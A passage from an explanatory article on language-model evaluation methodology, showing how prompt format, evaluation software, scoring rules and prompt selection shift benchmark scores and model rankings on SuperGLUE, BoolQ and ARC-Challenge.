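| TinyLlama-1.1B | 63.6 | 11 | 60.7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1B | 56.6 | 12 | 56.8 | 10 |
| OLMo-1B | 51.3 | 13 | 37.9 | 13 |

MPT-7B falls from fifth place to twelfth and Llama-2-7B from third to ninth. Of the 78 pairs of models, 21 change order. Both columns use the same items, labels and number of examples, so a reader who saw only "BoolQ, five examples" could not tell which ranking to expect.

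Guessing explains most of the change in ranking. Always answering "yes" scores about 62%, and with 1,000 items the 95% margin is about three points. Ten models clearly beat that baseline in the completion format, but only four do in the lettered one. Those four keep the same order in both formats. Every reversal involves at least one model whose lettered score is no better than the baseline, and label bias can change such a score substantially. Llama-2-7B gets 86% right when it only has to say "yes" or "no", so it can evidently answer these questions, but it can't reliably turn its answer into a letter.

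A ranking of small models is therefore reliable only to the extent that the format lets them score above guessing. Checking whether each model beats the majority baseline would have shown, without a second prompt, that the lettered ranking was mostly noise.

### One model, several programs

Two teams that intend to run the same test may get different scores because they use different software. The LM Evaluation Harness, the package from the research group EleutherAI that Collado-Montañez and colleagues used, includes an example in its SuperGLUE notes. The notes list development-set scores for T5 v1.1 Base, a model of about 250 million parameters, from both the harness and T5x, Google's software for the T5 family.

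| Task | T5x | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 78.47 | 79.36 |
| CB (macro-F1 / accuracy) | 83.93 / 87.5 | 83.63 / 87.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 63 |
| MultiRC (F1 / exact match) | 73.81 / 33.26 | 73.45 / 33.26 |
| ReCoRD (F1 / exact match) | 71.34 / 70.09 | 68.86 / 69.85 |
| RTE | 78.7 | 78.34 |
| WiC | 63.64 | 65.83 |
| WSC | 75 | 75.96 |
| Average | 69.47 | 71.35 |

On most tasks the model's two scores agree to within about a point, but on COPA they differ by 13 items out of 100, which accounts for 1.6 of the 1.9 points between the averages. The notes don't explain the difference. A gap that large on COPA would normally count as significant between two models, but here both scores come from the same model. The harness's ReCoRD results also list F1 as lower than exact match, which is impossible because every exact match earns full F1. Somebody probably swapped the two numbers.

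Outside SuperGLUE, Gu and colleagues collected published scores for the science test ARC-Challenge from six sources. Llama-2-7B's scores ranged from 43.2 to 53.7. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B were less than a point apart, at 59.4 and 60.2. In Meta's documentation for Llama 3, where the test used lettered options, they scored 67.6 and 78.6. Mixing sources can even reverse the order of two models, since Llama-2-7B scored 53.1 on the leaderboard and the larger Llama-2-13B scored only 49.4 in Meta's Llama 2 paper.

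Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, compared the same two formats on ARC-Challenge without solved examples. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 50.1% in the completion format to 72.4% with lettered options, Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, and Llama-2-7B's barely changed, from 43.5% to 42.8%. Mistral's lead over Llama therefore grew from about 7 points to about 30.

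They conclude that the choice of prompt affects rankings, but in their ARC results only Falcon-7B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX change order. Both score near the guessing level of 25% when the options are lettered. The gaps between models varied much more than their order. An earlier comparison they cite supports their conclusion more strongly, because three programs for running the knowledge test MMLU gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently.

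### What the software does by default

The LM Evaluation Harness has more than one version of SuperGLUE, so "tested with the harness" can refer to different tests. Its notes list one set of prompts from an earlier version and another that imitates the T5 paper. BigScience, an open research collaboration, also maintained a separate version of the harness that used prompts from PromptSource, a shared template collection, and warned that it was not backwards compatible with the original. According to Biderman and colleagues, the main harness now supports those prompts too.

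The harness's tutorial, *your first task*, uses BoolQ as its example. The table compares the tutorial's settings with those for GPT-3 and T0, an early instruction-trained model.

| | GPT-3 | Harness | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for BoolQ | [passage] question: [question]? answer: | [passage] Question: [question]? Answer: | several templates per task |
| Label words for BoolQ | yes, no | yes, no | depend on the template |
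| Scoring of longer answers | mostly log-probability per token | total, and log-probability per character | total |

The harness prompt differs from GPT-3's only in its capital letters, so its users have in effect inherited a wording from 2020.

The harness's per-character score favors "yes" on BoolQ because "yes" is longer than "no". Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.40. The logarithms are −1.20 and −0.92, and dividing them by three and two letters gives −0.40 and −0.46, so "yes" wins although "no" is more probable. This helps accuracy because most BoolQ answers are "yes". Gu and colleagues found that the per-character rule gave the best BoolQ score for seven of their 15 models, as many as the uncorrected rule did, but they rejected it because its advantage comes only from the difference in word length.

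Metrics also differ. A task list from an older copy of the harness, which Ecosyste.ms preserves, gives plain accuracy for MultiRC instead of the official F1 and exact match. A baseline that always gives the same answer can score 57.2 by accuracy but about 30 by the official metrics, a difference that would add 3.4 points to its SuperGLUE average. A paper that copies the accuracy into a table of official scores therefore makes its model look better than it is.

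The harness's *Task Configuration Reference* requires developers to raise a task's version number whenever a change makes new scores no longer comparable with old ones. Scores with the same task name and version number are therefore reasonably safe to compare, but scores reported with only the software's name are not.

### Two approaches to a common standard

The developers of the harness do not prescribe which benchmarks to run, but they choose a default procedure for each one. According to Biderman and colleagues, the developers first follow any procedure that the companies and groups that train language models agree on. If there is none, they use an official implementation if a clear one exists, then any procedure evaluators agree on, and finally whichever common version they prefer.

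They defend giving priority to model trainers' set-ups partly on the practical grounds that trainers are hard to persuade and many withhold their models, so others can only match the set-ups they publish. Matching them makes new scores comparable with old ones, but it also gives developers the most say over how their own models are tested. SuperGLUE's original procedure doesn't settle whose set-up to use, because it specified no prompts.

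In OLMES, Gu and colleagues instead specify the exact prompt, five solved examples, the scoring rule and the test items for each of ten multiple-choice tasks, and give a reason for each choice. They test each model in both the completion and the lettered format and count only the better score, because weak models answer at random when they have to choose a letter, while the completion format understates the ability of strong models. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-70B scored 69.0 in the completion format and 93.7 in the lettered one.

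On BoolQ, this rule keeps Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B from being judged by their low lettered scores. But on tasks where the completion format limits how high models can score, the rule can compare one model's lettered score with another's completion score. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B's OLMES score is 78.6, from the lettered format, and Llama-2-7B's is 54.2, from the completion format. The gap is 24.4 points, but it falls to 5.4 when both models are scored in the completion format. Part of the larger gap reflects Mistral's ability to use the lettered format, which is a real skill but separate from knowledge of science.

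Neither approach has become a complete standard for SuperGLUE. Researchers still used the harness's SuperGLUE templates in 2025 and 2026, and the harness offers a choice of prompt sets and scores. OLMES as published covers only one of the eight tasks, BoolQ. Their developers also disagree about how to average MMLU's 57 subjects. Gu and colleagues give every subject equal weight, whereas Biderman and colleagues call it correct to give every question equal weight and report that the choice can shift a score by several points.

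### One prompt, the best prompt or an average

An experimenter who compares two models can give both the same prompt, find the best prompt for each, or average over several. This choice can change which model wins, as an invented example shows. Model A averages 70% over a large pool of templates with a standard deviation of 2 points, and model B averages 68% with a standard deviation of 6. On average, A wins by two points. With one template drawn at random, A wins about 62% of the time if the scores are normal and independent. With the best of ten templates for each model, B wins, with an expected score of about 77% against 73% for A.

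Testing with a single fixed prompt shows only which model does better with that wording. It takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and suits the paired test. But it favours models whose training included similar prompts, and whichever model the experimenter had in mind when writing the prompt. Developers can also tune a model to a known prompt. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to fit the separators that a particular version of the harness used on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which raised scores without improving the abilities the tasks were meant to measure.

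Using the best prompt for each model comes closer to measuring what each model can do. This suits someone who will choose a model, tune a prompt on plenty of labelled data and then use it for a long time. But it favours models with erratic scores, like model B, and models on which the experimenter spent more effort. If the experimenter chooses each model's best prompt using the test items, chance inflates the more erratic model's score more.

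Average accuracy over templates estimates what a user can expect from a reasonable prompt without tuning. It favours models whose accuracy varies little between templates, including those that saw many templates during instruction training. The result depends on which templates are included, because a few badly worded ones can lower one model's average but not another's. A model's accuracy may also be steady because it is guessing, so the average should be reported with the majority baseline.

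The number of templates matters too. On film reviews, the averages of Falcon-1B and Falcon-7B differ by 12 points, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 23 points for a single draw of templates and examples. If the draws are independent, the difference reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 15 draws. Fewer should be enough if both models get the same draws and respond to them similarly.

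The average is usually the most informative of the three for comparing small models on SuperGLUE, because few readers will use the paper's exact prompt and a few-shot test leaves no labels for tuning. Gu and colleagues decided against averaging over their four prompt versions because it would have moved scores by at most 1.4 points and taken four times the computation. That is a fair objection for prompts as similar as theirs, but it is weaker for SuperGLUE's smaller tasks. CB, COPA, RTE, WiC and WSC have 1,175 development items in total, so running ten templates on all five means scoring 11,750 items, fewer than the 18,118 for one template on BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD.
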